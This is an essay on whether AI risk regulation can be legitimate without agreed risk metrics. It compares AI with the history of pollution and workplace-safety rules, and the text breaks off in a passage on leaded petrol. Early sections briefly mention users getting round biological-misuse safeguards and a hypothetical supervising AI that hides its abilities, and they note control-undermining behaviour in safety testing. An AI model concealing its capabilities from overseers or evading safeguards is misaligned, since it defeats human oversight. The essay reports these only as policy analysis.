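# Can AI risk regulation be legitimate without an agreed measure of risk?

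## What makes risk regulation legitimate, and what counts as a risk measure?

Risk regulation is the part of public law that limits an activity because of the harm it might do. Governments apply it to factories, reactors, medicines and aircraft, and in the last few years they have started to apply it to artificial intelligence (AI). California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover the companies that build the most capable AI models. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), both laws define a catastrophic risk as one that would contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage. This definition sets a numerical threshold for how severe the harm must be, but not for how likely it must be.

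One argument against AI rules is that they lack the kind of numbers that gave pollution rules their authority. An official who limits a pollutant in drinking water can cite parts per million and an estimate of the deaths the limit will prevent, but an official who orders a company to hold back an AI model has neither figure. On this view, AI rules will have no authority until somebody produces equivalent numbers.

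The argument's assumptions about AI are largely right. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on methods for analysing AI risk, repeats the complaint that machine learning has no agreed standard for quantifying catastrophic risk. It contrasts this with climate science, where researchers can build probability models on things they have defined and measured, such as sea levels and extinction rates. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, write that AI capabilities and deployment are rising faster than the ability to measure and manage the risks. The argument's assumptions about pollution and about where authority comes from are much less secure.

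Catastrophic AI risk here means the chance that an AI system contributes to harm on a very large scale, through misuse, accident or loss of human control. In one example of misuse, a chatbot helps a few people with no laboratory training make a pathogen by coaching them past the steps they would have got wrong. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule this out. By July 2026, according to the Singapore document, models were beating PhD-level experts on some tests of biological and chemical misuse, and users could consistently get round the safeguards. It is hard to assess how far the shortage of materials and equipment would still stop such a group.

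Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. A developer might use one AI system to supervise others and find out too late that the supervisor had been hiding its abilities. The *International AI Safety Report*, which covers evidence up to December 2025, judged that systems at the time lacked the abilities needed for loss of control. The Singapore document, five months later, describes behaviour that undermines control as both a major practical problem for safety testing and an early warning.

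### Three senses of legitimacy

People who call a rule illegitimate may mean different things. *Legitimacy and the Constitution* (Fallon, 2005) separates legal, sociological and moral legitimacy, and a version of that division applies to regulators.

*Legal authority* means that a rule is within the regulator's powers and survives review by a court. *Public acceptance* means that people in fact regard the regulator and its rules as rightful. This sociological sense of legitimacy goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, who treated legitimacy as a belief that people hold, and Metzger's *Considering Legitimacy* (2020) examines it for the US Supreme Court. *Reasoned justification* means that the regulator can give reasons that the people its rules burden could accept. This is close to the view of the philosopher John Rawls, who asked whether the state can justify its use of coercion. The Stanford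 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) contrasts Weber with Rawls and then quotes David Beetham, whose view lies between theirs. Beetham holds that power is legitimate "because it can be justified in terms of" the beliefs of the people under it. A regulator would fail this test if nobody outside the agency recognised its reasons as reasons, however good they were.

The American seat-belt interlock shows that a safety rule can be lawful and effective without being accepted by the public. From August 1973, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration required that new cars refuse to start until the people in front had fastened their belts. The agency's legal authority was sound, and a court upheld its rules on restraints, according to course notes from LSU Law. The device also worked. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) reports that observers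 in 19 cities found belts in use in about 67 percent of cars with the interlock, against 28 percent of the previous year's cars, which had only a buzzer and a light. But many drivers disconnected the interlock, and in 1974 Congress forbade the agency to require it, the same report says.

The agency replaced it with a rule requiring a seat-belt reminder, a light and a chime lasting four to eight seconds. The rule was lawful and still applied three decades later, but the Transportation Research Board could find no empirical justification for it. In a trial with rental cars at Phoenix airport, 13.1 percent of drivers with the eight-second reminder wore their belts, compared with 12.8 percent of drivers with no reminder.

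The rule with the good number was therefore abolished, while the one with the bad number remained in force. This is not a clean test, because the best figures on the interlock came out after Congress had acted. Before then, the agency had paid for only one comparison, which found no significant gain over a buzzer. The episode also shows that a loss of legitimacy in one sense can lead to a loss in another, since drivers' anger led Congress to end the agency's legal power to require interlocks. In the 1983 *State Farm* case, the Supreme Court ruled that the Department of Transportation could not withdraw a later restraint rule without a proper explanation, which made a lack of reasons a legal defect.

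### Four kinds of metric

"AI needs better metrics" is a sentence almost everyone in the field would sign, partly because the word covers four different things.

| Kind of metric | Pollution and older technologies | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Physical quantity | Parts per billion of a solvent in water | Arithmetic operations spent on training a model |
| Capability score | Closest relative: a laboratory toxicity test | Steps an AI agent completes in a simulated attack on a company's network |
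| Risk measure | Expected deaths per year | Expected yearly damage from the extra cybercrime a model makes possible |
| Threshold | One catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours | 10^25 training operations, in the EU's AI Act |

A threshold can be set on any of the other three, which causes a lot of confusion. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects examples from other industries. British nuclear regulators, for instance, set limits on a risk measure. They treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. The EU's figure of 10^25 operations is a limit on a physical quantity, which Koessler and colleagues call a very imperfect proxy for risk, though easy to measure early. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, which are stated abilities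 that trigger safeguards. A law or company policy can therefore contain many thresholds even if nobody has estimated a risk.

Measuring risk does not determine how much of it is too much. Somebody has to decide that, and *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems statistically, argues that engineers cannot set an acceptable failure rate on the public's behalf. No major jurisdiction has yet chosen one for high-risk AI. Koessler and colleagues also think regulators are the most legitimate people to set these limits.

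On the pollution side of the comparison, a concentration is not a measure of risk either. Suppose a chemist finds five parts per billion of a solvent in a city's water. The essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* sets out the four steps an agency must take to estimate expected deaths from that figure. The agency first determines whether the solvent can cause a harm such as cancer (hazard identification). It then estimates how much harm each amount does (dose-response assessment), and how many people swallow the solvent and how much of it (exposure assessment). Finally, it combines these results (risk characterisation).

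The estimated number of deaths depends heavily on the dose-response step, as some invented figures show. If a lifetime of drinking this water adds one in 100,000 to a person's chance of a fatal cancer, a city of a million people should expect ten extra deaths over a lifetime. If the body can instead cope with the solvent below ten parts per billion, the city should expect none. The chemist measures five parts per billion in both cases. An official who cites both the concentration and the expected deaths is therefore citing a measurement and the output of a model. US agencies and companies fought for years over real dose-response choices of this kind, which can change an estimate by orders of magnitude.

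A capability score needs the same sort of treatment before it says anything about risk. For misuse, Anterola and colleagues write expected harm as

E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h the harm from each success. The model's contribution is the difference between this figure with AI and without it. Take 1,000 attempts a year at a success rate of 2 percent and a million dollars of damage each time: the expected damage is $20 million. If an AI model raises the success rate to 3 percent and changes nothing else, the figure becomes $30 million and the model has added ten. A high score in a simulated attack is evidence about P, and rather indirect evidence, since real targets differ from the simulation. It gives no information about how many people will try. When Anterola and colleagues applied the same structure to biological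 weapons, they concluded that the evidence was too thin to support a number.

### Randomness and ignorance

Two regulators each announce a 1 percent yearly chance of a serious accident. The first has records of 100 accidents over 10,000 plant-years. The second averaged the estimates of two experts, one who said practically zero and one who said 2 percent.

The first regulator faces randomness. Nobody can predict which plant will fail next, but the failure rate is well known and an insurer could price it. The second faces ignorance, because nobody knows the rate. Economists often call these "risk" and "uncertainty", after Frank Knight, who made the distinction in 1921. More data will reduce the second regulator's ignorance, but no amount would let the first predict where the next accident will be.

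The distinction is easy to lose in a mathematical model. *Dark Speculation* describes catastrophic loss with two variables, the number of events up to time t, N(t), and the size of the loss in each event, Z. Randomness is the variation in both variables when their distributions are known. For AI catastrophes, the distributions themselves are in doubt because there is no series of past events from which to estimate them. An analyst can still choose a rate, run the model and report a result to two decimal places. *The Challenge of Quantification* (Di Fiore, Kuc-Czarnecka and colleagues, 2022), a review of research on the social role of numbers, describes modern computation as generally reducing uncertainty to Knight's kind of risk, as if the odds were known.

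Regulators have to make decisions even when they don't know the risk. A commentary from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) argues that when the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown, somebody has to use judgement, and that a technology should be kept off the market when "waiting and learning" is no longer prudent. This rule is sensible but includes no number, so two sensible people could apply it to the same AI model and disagree. Pollution regulators also rely on judgement. No one observes the few extra cancers that a low dose causes in a large city, so regulators estimate them from an assumed curve. The difference between pollution and AI on this point is one of degree, though it may be very large.

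### Why weak officials like numbers

The historian Theodore Porter (2020) argues in *Trust in Numbers*, first published in 1995, that officials turn to numerical rules when they are weak and distrusted. A decision that follows from a rule is more acceptable because it does not look like a favour or a whim. In a line that Di Fiore and colleagues quote, Porter writes that "objectivity lends authority to officials who have very little of their own". He attributes the pressure to use numbers to politics, rather than to the more obvious explanation that governments copied science's success with measurement.

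People with secure standing resist such rules. Victorian actuaries and accountants kept the government from imposing standard accounts on insurance companies by telling it to rely on their skill and judgement, as Jerome Ravetz recounts in *In Numbers We Trust*, his review of Porter's book in *Issues in Science and Technology*. Leading American accountants made the same argument in the 1920s and 1930s and largely lost, because regulators wanted standard categories and did not trust the accountants' interpretations.

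Porter's main case is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built flood defences and waterways. According to Porter's chapter *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, people usually trusted the Corps' figures early in the twentieth century, so the Corps had little need for a standard method. The congressmen who oversaw it wanted projects for their own districts and seldom asked hard questions. Then a 1936 flood control act required the Corps to find that a project's benefits exceeded its costs before Congress could authorise it. Spending on water projects grew enormously in the same years, and so did the opposition.

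Porter (1996), in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, describes the fights that followed. Electricity companies, which saw public dams as creeping socialism, told Congress that the Corps had exaggerated the value of hydropower by ignoring how demand changes over the day. Railroads challenged the figures for canals and made the engineers explain how they had sampled, how much freight they expected and what interest rate they had assumed. The companies won few of these fights, but they made it very hard for the Corps to justify a project by its own discretion.

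The Corps faced worse trouble from another federal agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation dams. Both wanted to build the same large dam on the Kings River in California. Under a presidential directive, the balance of benefits between irrigation and flood control would decide which agency got the job. The agencies calculated benefits differently and reached contradictory results. Congress backed the Corps, President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and they fought openly for more than a decade. To avoid another such fight, the agencies had to accept uniform methods, developed under the supervision of the Bureau of the Budget and increasingly with the help of academic economists.

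In this history, distrust comes before the numbers. The Kings River calculations settled nothing while each side used its own method, and it took a political decision to impose a common one. One American agency is limited evidence for a theory of government, but the British actuaries support Porter's case, since they kept their discretion for as long as people in power trusted them.

The main criticism of governing by numbers is that a calculation can hide a political choice from the people it affects. Di Fiore and colleagues write that quantification draws attention to issues that can be counted and away from the rest, and that anyone who wants to contest a number usually needs another number, which takes staff and money that ordinary citizens do not have. Ravetz adds that when analysts conceal how uncertain their inputs are, their outputs are meaningless, and gives the calculations behind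 President Reagan's missile-defence programme as an example. These critics object to excess and abuse, and Di Fiore and colleagues state that they are not refuting quantification itself. Governing without numbers also has a poor record. Ravetz connects the closed and informal British style of regulation with the complacency that let mad cow disease spread. Porter points out that a tax system in which experts told each of us what we owed might work better than the present rules, but we would soon suspect the experts of abusing their power.

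Officials can respond to distrust with numbers and still be distrusted. People in the Chehalis Basin in Washington state have argued over flood control for more than a century. Cost-benefit studies failed to break the deadlock and even contributed to it, according to a Cato Institute article that presents the case as typical. The risk-communication expert Peter Sandman argued in 1993, in a passage that the forever-chemicals essay quotes, that officials who ignore the public and cannot be trusted remain tyrants, however good their data.

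An agreed measure of AI risk would give companies and citizens something definite to challenge, as the railroads challenged the freight forecasts, and having to defend it would probably make regulators reason more carefully. But people may demand a measure because they distrust those who would do the measuring. If numbers gave pollution law its authority, the quarrels over that law should have died down once the agencies had them.

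## Did numbers give environmental regulation its legitimacy?

The main American environmental and workplace-safety laws are about a decade older than the risk numbers that people now associate with them. About 20 million Americans took part in the first Earth Day in April 1970, and that September the Senate passed the Clean Air Act 73 to 0. The law required officials to set limits on air pollution that would protect public health with an adequate margin of safety, but it did not require them to estimate how many people would die under each limit.

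Congress did have evidence of harm, and the harm was large enough to see without a mathematical model. While considering the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, a Senate committee noted that byssinosis, a lung disease caused by breathing cotton dust, affected up to 30 percent of workers in some rooms of some American mills. The committee also cited statistics suggesting that 20,000 out of 50,000 insulation workers would die of diseases linked to asbestos. Ten years later, the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed these examples and found the risk in all of them "unquestionably significant".

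Under the Act, the Secretary of Labor sets limits on toxic materials so that, as far as feasible, no employee suffers "material impairment of health" over a working life. Congress decided how much protection workers should get by debating the wording of this standard. The draft had said "any impairment". Senator Dominick objected that employers in Florida could hardly protect their staff from every mosquito, and the sponsors accepted the narrower "material".

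Specialists were also setting limits without an agreed way to calculate risk. *The Significant Risk Test and OSHA's Attempts to Regulate Toxic Substances*, a 1981 comment in the Ohio State Law Journal, reports that American industrial hygienists recommended a ceiling for benzene, a solvent and an ingredient of motor fuel, of 100 parts per million (ppm) of air in 1946 and had lowered it to 10 by 1974. Courts accepted limits that rested on judgement. Between 1974 and 1978, three federal appeals courts upheld new limits on asbestos, vinyl chloride and coke-oven fumes. In the asbestos case, the judges reasoned that questions on the frontiers of science depend more on policy judgement than on fact. In the vinyl chloride case, the court told manufacturers to have more faith in their own technology.

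Regulators therefore had legal authority, and apparently considerable public support, before they had risk measures. But the laws had won that support by dealing with heavy exposures and visible disease. Regulators ran into trouble when they turned to doses at which nobody could see the harm.

### Zero tolerance

Under the Delaney Clause, which Congress added to the food laws in 1958, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may not approve a food additive that causes cancer in people or animals at any dose. The agency needs only to identify a hazard, regardless of how much of the additive people eat. In 1977 it proposed to ban saccharin because rats fed large amounts of it had developed bladder tumours. A person would have had to drink hundreds of cans of diet soda a day to match the rats' dose, and saccharin was then the only artificial sweetener on the American market. Many dieters and diabetics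 complained. Congress suspended the ban that year and required a warning label instead. It dropped the label in 2000, after scientists concluded that the tumours depended on features of rat biology.

The saccharin affair is good evidence for people who want numbers. A lawful ban lost public support at least partly because officials could not consider the size of the risk.

Yet having a risk estimate did not help the FDA in the 1980s, when it tried to approve two dyes on the ground that their risks were trivial. Congress had extended the zero-tolerance rule to colourings in 1960. The FDA put the lifetime cancer risk from one of the dyes, Orange No. 17, at no more than one in 19 billion, but in 1987 a federal appeals court ruled that the law allowed no exception for trivial risks. The rule still applies, and in January 2025 the FDA used it to withdraw approval for the dye Red No. 3, while saying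 that the dye causes cancer in rats in a way that does not occur in people. Nothing like the saccharin revolt followed, probably because few people would miss the dye.

By the 1970s, laboratories could detect chemicals at parts per billion, and research on cancer suggested that some supposedly safe doses might not be safe. Regulators had hundreds of substances to judge and no agreed method. In *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, Miranda Bogen recounts that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the FDA and two other federal agencies produced wildly different estimates of risk from the same studies because they used different methods to extrapolate from high doses to low ones. Companies and public-interest groups sued, and scientific advisory committees disagreed openly. By the early 1980s, in Bogen's account, the perceived legitimacy of federal risk regulation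 was in serious trouble. The first large set of risk estimates therefore appeared during the crisis and probably made it worse.

### The Benzene decision

The most important lawsuit concerned an agency that declined to quantify a risk. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) adopted a benzene limit of 10 ppm in 1971. In 1974 the government's research institute for workplace health saw a "distinct possibility" that benzene caused leukaemia, but did not ask for a lower limit because every known case involved very high exposure. In 1976 the institute called the proof conclusive and asked for the lowest possible limit, although it still lacked data on how the risk varied with the dose. OSHA cut the limit to 1 ppm in 1978.

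OSHA reasoned that benzene causes cancer in people and that industry had not proved any level of it safe. In such cases, the agency's policy was to presume that every level above zero carried some risk. It read the Act as then requiring the lowest feasible limit, and it judged 1 ppm feasible. It never estimated how many workers were falling ill at 10 ppm, and it said that the data did not allow it to draw a dose-response curve. When it invited comments on the proposal, it asked whether 1 ppm was the lowest feasible limit, not whether 10 ppm was dangerous.

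The evidence of harm near the old limit was weak. The Dow Chemical Company had found three leukaemia deaths among 594 workers, where 0.2 would be expected, and those three had apparently never breathed more than 2 to 9 ppm of benzene. But according to the study, the men had probably worked with other carcinogens too, and Dow had found no leukaemia deaths among workers with much higher benzene exposure. The new limit would reduce the exposure of some 35,000 people, and OSHA expected it to cost about $266 million in equipment and up to $205 million in first-year running costs.

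In July 1980 the Supreme Court struck the limit down by five votes to four, though the majority disagreed on the reasons. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote the leading opinion. He held that a workplace can be safe without being free of risk, so OSHA first had to find that workers faced a significant risk and that a new limit would reduce it. The agency had to show that the risk more likely than not existed, but it had left industry to prove that 10 ppm was safe.

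Stevens gave two examples of what "significant" might mean. A one-in-a-billion chance that a drink of chlorinated water will give someone a fatal cancer is clearly not significant. If the odds are one in a thousand that regularly inhaling petrol vapour will be fatal, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant and act on it. These odds differ by a factor of a million, and Stevens left OSHA to decide where between them to draw the line. He wrote that the requirement "is not a mathematical straitjacket". OSHA did not have to calculate the exact probability of harm or wait for workers to die, and it could use cautious assumptions as long as reputable scientists supported them.

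OSHA's opponents had given it a usable number. An industry witness had drawn a dose-response curve and calculated that, on the most cautious extrapolation, current exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. OSHA refused to rely on a figure that low. But over a 45-year working life, that rate comes to 15 deaths in 30,000 workers, or one in 2,000. This is half the one-in-1,000 risk that Stevens thought a reasonable person might act on, and 500,000 times the one-in-a-billion risk he dismissed. OSHA could have built a respectable case on the industry's own upper estimate, but it chose to argue that the law did not require an estimate.

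In 1987, after workers had waited nine years, OSHA reissued the 1 ppm limit, this time with a quantitative risk assessment. The assessment changed the rule's legal standing but not the limit, which is still in force.

Whether a regulator needs a risk estimate for its legal authority depends on what legislatures and courts have required. OSHA lost because it lacked an estimate showing a significant risk, a requirement Stevens derived from a phrase in one statute, under which a standard must be "reasonably necessary or appropriate" to provide safe employment. Three appeals courts had upheld limits under the same statute without asking for such a finding. A year later, the Supreme Court held in a case about cotton dust that OSHA did not have to weigh the costs of a limit against its benefits. Many pollution laws have no test of significant risk, and under them regulators could require good equipment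 or order the lead out of petrol. The FDA later lost a case because it relied on a risk estimate where the law forbade it.

### The Red Book

Congress responded to the quarrelling by having the FDA commission a study from the National Academy of Sciences. The Academy's operating arm, the National Research Council, published *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* in 1983, known as the Red Book after its cover. It introduced the four steps, from hazard identification to risk characterisation, for turning a substance's concentration into an estimate of deaths.

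The committee also distinguished *risk assessment* from *risk management*. Assessors estimate how large a harm is and how sure they can be of it, and managers decide what to do about it, given the costs, the law and the public's wishes. In the benzene case, assessors would estimate how many leukaemias 10 ppm would cause, while managers would decide whether one death in 2,000 workers justified spending $266 million on equipment. When officials mix the two tasks, they can adjust the estimate to suit a decision they have already made, or present a political choice as scientifically necessary.

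The line is hard to maintain because assessors constantly reach questions that the science can't answer. The committee wanted agencies to write down in advance the default assumptions they would use to fill these gaps. Defaults let assessors finish the job and stop an agency from changing its method to favor or disfavor particular chemicals. But someone has to choose the defaults, and the data may not show which ones to choose.

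Suppose researchers follow two groups of 1,000 workers. Those in one group receive 100 units of a chemical each, and those in the other receive 50. The researchers then want to know what will happen to a city of a million people who receive 0.1 unit each. They try two models, where R is a person's added risk of fatal cancer and d is the dose:

Linear: R = 0.0005 × d

Threshold: R = 0 up to 10 units, and R = 0.05 × (d − 10) / 90 above that

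| Group | Extra fatal cancers observed | Linear model | Threshold model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 workers at 100 units | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1,000 workers at 50 units | 24 | 25 | 22 |
| 1 million residents at 0.1 unit | Too few to detect | 50 | 0 |

Both models fit the data on the workers well, since a difference of one or two cases could easily be chance. In the city, one model predicts 50 deaths and the other none. A $100 million filtration plant would cost $2 million per life saved if the first model is right, and would save no one if the second is.

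Counting deaths in the city would not settle the question. About 20 percent of Americans die of solid cancers, so the city should expect 200,000 such deaths among its present residents anyway. Chance would commonly move that total by several hundred, so 50 extra deaths would be undetectable. A much larger study of workers might rule out a threshold at 10 units, but it would provide little evidence about a threshold at 1.

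American regulators have usually chosen the linear model for substances that cause cancer. They can defend the choice as cautious, but caution depends on a judgment about which mistake is worse. That judgment does not seem purely scientific, so the risk assessment already includes some risk management.

### Numbers that lost in court

The EPA had plenty of numbers when it banned asbestos. In 1989, after ten years of work, it issued a rule to phase out nearly all asbestos products. It estimated that the ban would save 202 lives, or 148 if lives saved in later years count for less, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million. In 1991 the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court that had first rejected the benzene limit, threw out most of the rule in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*.

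At the time, the Toxic Substances Control Act required the EPA to choose the least burdensome measure that would give adequate protection. The judges found that the agency had compared a ban with doing nothing and had not properly assessed the milder options in between. They also went through its figures for each product. The ban on asbestos pipe would save three lives at a cost of $128 million to $227 million, or $43 million to $76 million per life. The judges remarked that more than a dozen Americans would die from swallowing toothpicks over the same 13 years.

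By the EPA's totals, the whole ban cost roughly $2 million to $5 million per life saved, which was not extreme for a safety rule at the time. The same assessment could make the ban look sensible if the products were taken together or absurd if they were taken singly, and it gave no basis for choosing between the two. There was no serious doubt that asbestos kills people. The dispute was over how to value lives, how to count future ones and how many alternatives an agency must study, and the EPA's figures gave the judges plenty to examine.

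OSHA's asbestos limit had survived in 1974 with much less quantitative analysis behind it. The comparison is imperfect because the two agencies worked under different statutes, and the EPA might have won if it had assessed the alternatives more fully. But the numbers did not give the ban legal authority or end the argument over it. Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement in 2016, and the EPA banned the one type of asbestos still in commercial use in 2024. *The Trump Administration's Pro-Cancer Agenda*, an October 2026 brief from the environmental group NRDC, listed the phase-out of asbestos among the standards that the administration was "revisiting".

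### The radiation model

Radiation protection relies on an older default assumption than chemical regulation does, the linear no-threshold model. Under this model, any dose of radiation, however small, adds to the risk of cancer in proportion to its size. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian reactors and most radioactive materials, based its present standards on the model in 1991. By its own later account, the NRC acknowledged at the time that effects at very low doses were "not firmly established" and adopted the model as a matter of policy. It set the dose limit for workers so that their risk of dying from a radiation-induced cancer would roughly equal the risk of death in other industries.

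The model also supports a second requirement, that operators keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) even below the limit, since any dose is assumed to do some harm. In 2015 the NRC received three petitions to stop using the model, based partly on the claim that low doses are good for people. The agency rejected them in 2021 for lack of compelling evidence.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider both the model and ALARA, on the grounds that they "lack sound scientific basis and produce irrational results". The order was one of several meant to speed up reactor construction. Bogen describes it as an instruction to adopt threshold-based limits, but it only told the agency to "specifically consider" them.

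The NRC kept the model. Zhang (2026) reports in *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* that the agency, in its proposed rule of July 2026, described it as still "the most appropriate model" because no alternative has both scientific consensus and enough detail for a regulator to use. Recent evidence has not strengthened the case for a threshold below which radiation is harmless either. Two large continuing studies of radiation workers have so far found that some cancer risks rise in line with the dose even at low doses, according to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA*.

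But the NRC proposed to drop ALARA. It argued that operators and inspectors had come to read "as low as reasonably achievable" as "as low as possible", and that this had cost a lot of money without a matching gain in safety. The worker limit would stay at 5 rem a year (the rem is a unit of radiation dose), though a worker could exceed it somewhat in a single year if their total over several years stayed within bounds. Below the limit, operators would have specific duties, such as training workers who may receive more than 0.1 rem and monitoring those who may receive more than 0.5. They could decline to add further protection because of its cost, and the agency gives $5,200 for each rem avoided per person as an example cutoff. At that cutoff, an operator could refuse to spend $60,000 on shielding that would spare ten workers one rem each, because it would cost $6,000 per rem.

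That $5,200 figure depends on the linear model. The NRC obtained it by multiplying a value of about $9 million for a life by an added risk of roughly six in 10,000 for each rem. If low doses were harmless, an operator would have no reason to spend money reducing them.

In *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk*, the Union of Concerned Scientists objects that the agency confirmed the science while weakening the protection that rests on it. That is a fair description, but it is less clear that the NRC did anything improper. How far to push doses below a legal limit is a question for risk management, and people who accept the same dose-response curve can answer it differently. The change was still in preparation in late August 2026, according to *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026).

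### The end of a common source

In 1985 the EPA created the Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS) to make its assessments of toxicity more consistent. IRIS scientists carried out the first two steps of risk assessment, hazard identification and dose-response assessment, and published a toxicity value for each chemical. The offices that regulate air, water and waste then combined these values with estimates of exposure and wrote the rules. By 2026 IRIS had more than 500 assessments. Targ, Leopold and colleagues (2026) write in *EPA Moves to Dismantle the IRIS Centralized Chemical Risk Assessment* that these assessments contributed to drinking-water goals, air-pollution reviews, the clean-up of contaminated sites and the rules of many states.

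On April 27, 2026, the EPA's deputy administrator told the regulatory offices to carry out all four steps themselves and to review past decisions that had used IRIS values (Fotouhi, 2026, *Future Development and Use of Risk Assessments*). The old assessments remain public, with a disclaimer that they are not necessarily meant for setting regulatory limits. These instructions end the programme's role as the agency's shared source of new values, but they do not ban the use of old ones.

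Fotouhi's main complaint was that IRIS stacked one cautious assumption on another. The factors multiply, so an assessor who allows a factor of ten each for the difference between rats and people, for unusually sensitive people and for missing studies sets a limit 1,000 times lower. His leading example was ethylene oxide, a gas that hospitals' suppliers use to sterilise equipment. Critics said that the IRIS value was at least 10,000 times lower than the levels that occur naturally in the human body. When the EPA examined two of the choices behind the value, the shape of the curve and the use of a cautious statistical bound, it found that they had made the value up to five times too strict, which matters to a sterilising plant but is far less than a factor of 10,000.

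Independent scientists had also criticised IRIS. ProPublica reports that the National Academies objected to the organisation, length and clarity of its reviews more than a decade earlier, but later found significant progress. It also reports that the EPA had kept IRIS apart from the offices that write rules, to protect its science from industry, and that Fotouhi had once represented a company that uses ethylene oxide. The agency replies that he has met his ethics obligations and that any change to a rule must still go through a public process.

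Moving the work does not in itself violate the Red Book's principle, because the committee wanted a clear distinction between the two kinds of question but advised against putting assessors and managers in separate organisations. Fotouhi could also point out that choosing a curve or a safety factor is partly a policy judgement, and that different statutes might call for different choices. The danger is that an office that already knows what rule it wants will now choose the curve too. And as Targ and colleagues point out in advice to industrial clients, his memo supplied no new method, so the agency's offices may end up with different standards for the same chemical. IRIS was set up to fix this problem.

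### Who chooses the assumptions

Bogen draws the general lesson from these disputes that "whoever controls the default assumptions controls the conclusions", and that they can do so without making a political claim. In the invented city, an official who wanted to avoid the cost of a filtration plant could adopt the threshold model, which would remove the 50 deaths from the assessment. The official would not need to say that 50 lives were not worth $100 million. Bogen expects the same fight over AI. When a developer concludes that a model is fit for release, outsiders often cannot tell how far the developer's choice of test determined the answer.

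The argument is right about how much influence the assumptions have, but "controls" is too strong. OSHA chose a default for carcinogens that led straight to the lowest feasible limit, but the Supreme Court would not let it rely on that default. The NRC's default survived, yet the rule is changing anyway. The asbestos ban failed mainly because of how it treated costs and alternatives, and there was little dispute about the toxicology.

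On the other hand, a common method arguably makes disputes more rigorous even when it cannot settle them. Bogen partly agrees, writing that the Red Book's four steps let people disagree more clearly. A critic of the ethylene oxide value has to say which step went wrong and by how much, and other toxicologists can then check the answer. The president's order called the radiation model unsound, but the agency that had to carry out the order looked for a better model and reported that it had none. Without an accepted model and a body of studies, it would have been much easier for the agency to do what the president wanted.

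A shared estimate can also help people who have little power. *The EPA's data on cancer risk from air pollution has gone dark* (Mulkey, 2026) reports that communities near factories have used the agency's cancer-risk estimates for decades to hold polluters to account, and that the estimates failed to appear in 2026. When IRIS concluded in 2016 that ethylene oxide was a more potent carcinogen than previously believed, residents near plants that emitted it began to sue. The estimate did not calm anybody, and companies that used the gas attacked it. But it gave the residents a reason that a court or an agency would have to answer, which is a large part of what reasoned justification requires.

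How much a method constrains regulators seems to depend on who can change it and what they must do first. The linear radiation model underlies formal regulations, so to replace it the NRC would have to publish a proposal, answer significant objections and be ready to defend its reasons in court. But Congress never wrote IRIS into law, so an official could end its role with a six-page memo.

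## How did regulators limit pollution whose harm they could not calculate?

In 1973 the EPA ordered refiners to cut the lead in petrol, although nobody knew how many people the lead was harming or how many the cut would protect. Regulators later limited toxic factory emissions and ozone-destroying gases with similar gaps in their knowledge. They still had to give reasons, and some of those reasons withstood scrutiny much better than others.

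### Lead in petrol

American refiners had added lead to petrol since the 1920s to stop engines from knocking. By the early 1970s, exhaust accounted for about 90 percent of the lead in the air. Everyone agreed that lead is poisonous in large amounts and that people absorb some lead from the air. But people also take in lead from food, and small children swallow flakes of old lead paint. Once lead is in the blood, a doctor can't tell where it came from, so nobody knew how much of the lead in a city child came from cars or whether that amount did any damage.

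The Clean Air Act of 1970 let the EPA control a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare" or if it damaged pollution-control equipment. Craig Oren explains in *When Must EPA Set Ambient Air Quality Standards?* that this second power ensured that leaded petrol would eventually be phased out. Lead ruins catalytic converters, which carmakers were about to fit to new cars, so the EPA required petrol stations to sell an unleaded grade. The dispute over health was about how much lead older cars could burn in the meantime.

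In 1972 the EPA named a concentration of lead in the air above which it considered public health endangered. Critics attacked the figure, and a year later the agency conceded that it was virtually impossible to identify such a threshold. It argued instead that many city children and some adults already had too much lead in their bodies from all sources combined, and that petrol was a large source and the easiest to reduce. In November 1973 it ordered refiners to cut the average lead content of petrol in steps to half a gram per gallon.

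Makers of lead additives, including Ethyl Corporation and DuPont, sued. Refiners said they would need more crude oil to make the same amount of petrol, and the Arab oil embargo had just begun. Every federal department that commented on the EPA's first two health papers rejected the agency's case. The health secretary saw "no firm evidence" that lead from petrol was harming the general public, though he acknowledged that it might make people more vulnerable to poisoning from other sources.

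A panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, set the rule aside in December 1974 and published its reasons the following month. At the EPA's request, the full court reheard the case and upheld the rule by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976).

Judge J. Skelly Wright, who wrote for the majority, started from the ordinary meaning of the word. A hurricane can endanger a town that then escapes without a scratch. A law against danger is therefore a precautionary standard, one that lets the government act on a serious possible harm before anyone has proved it. Ethyl replied that the harm must at least be probable. Wright refused to fix any probability, because danger depends on severity too, and the public can be endangered by "a lesser risk of a greater harm". The risk needed to justify a rule, he wrote, is inversely proportional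 to the harm. In symbols, a regulator may act when

p ≥ k / s

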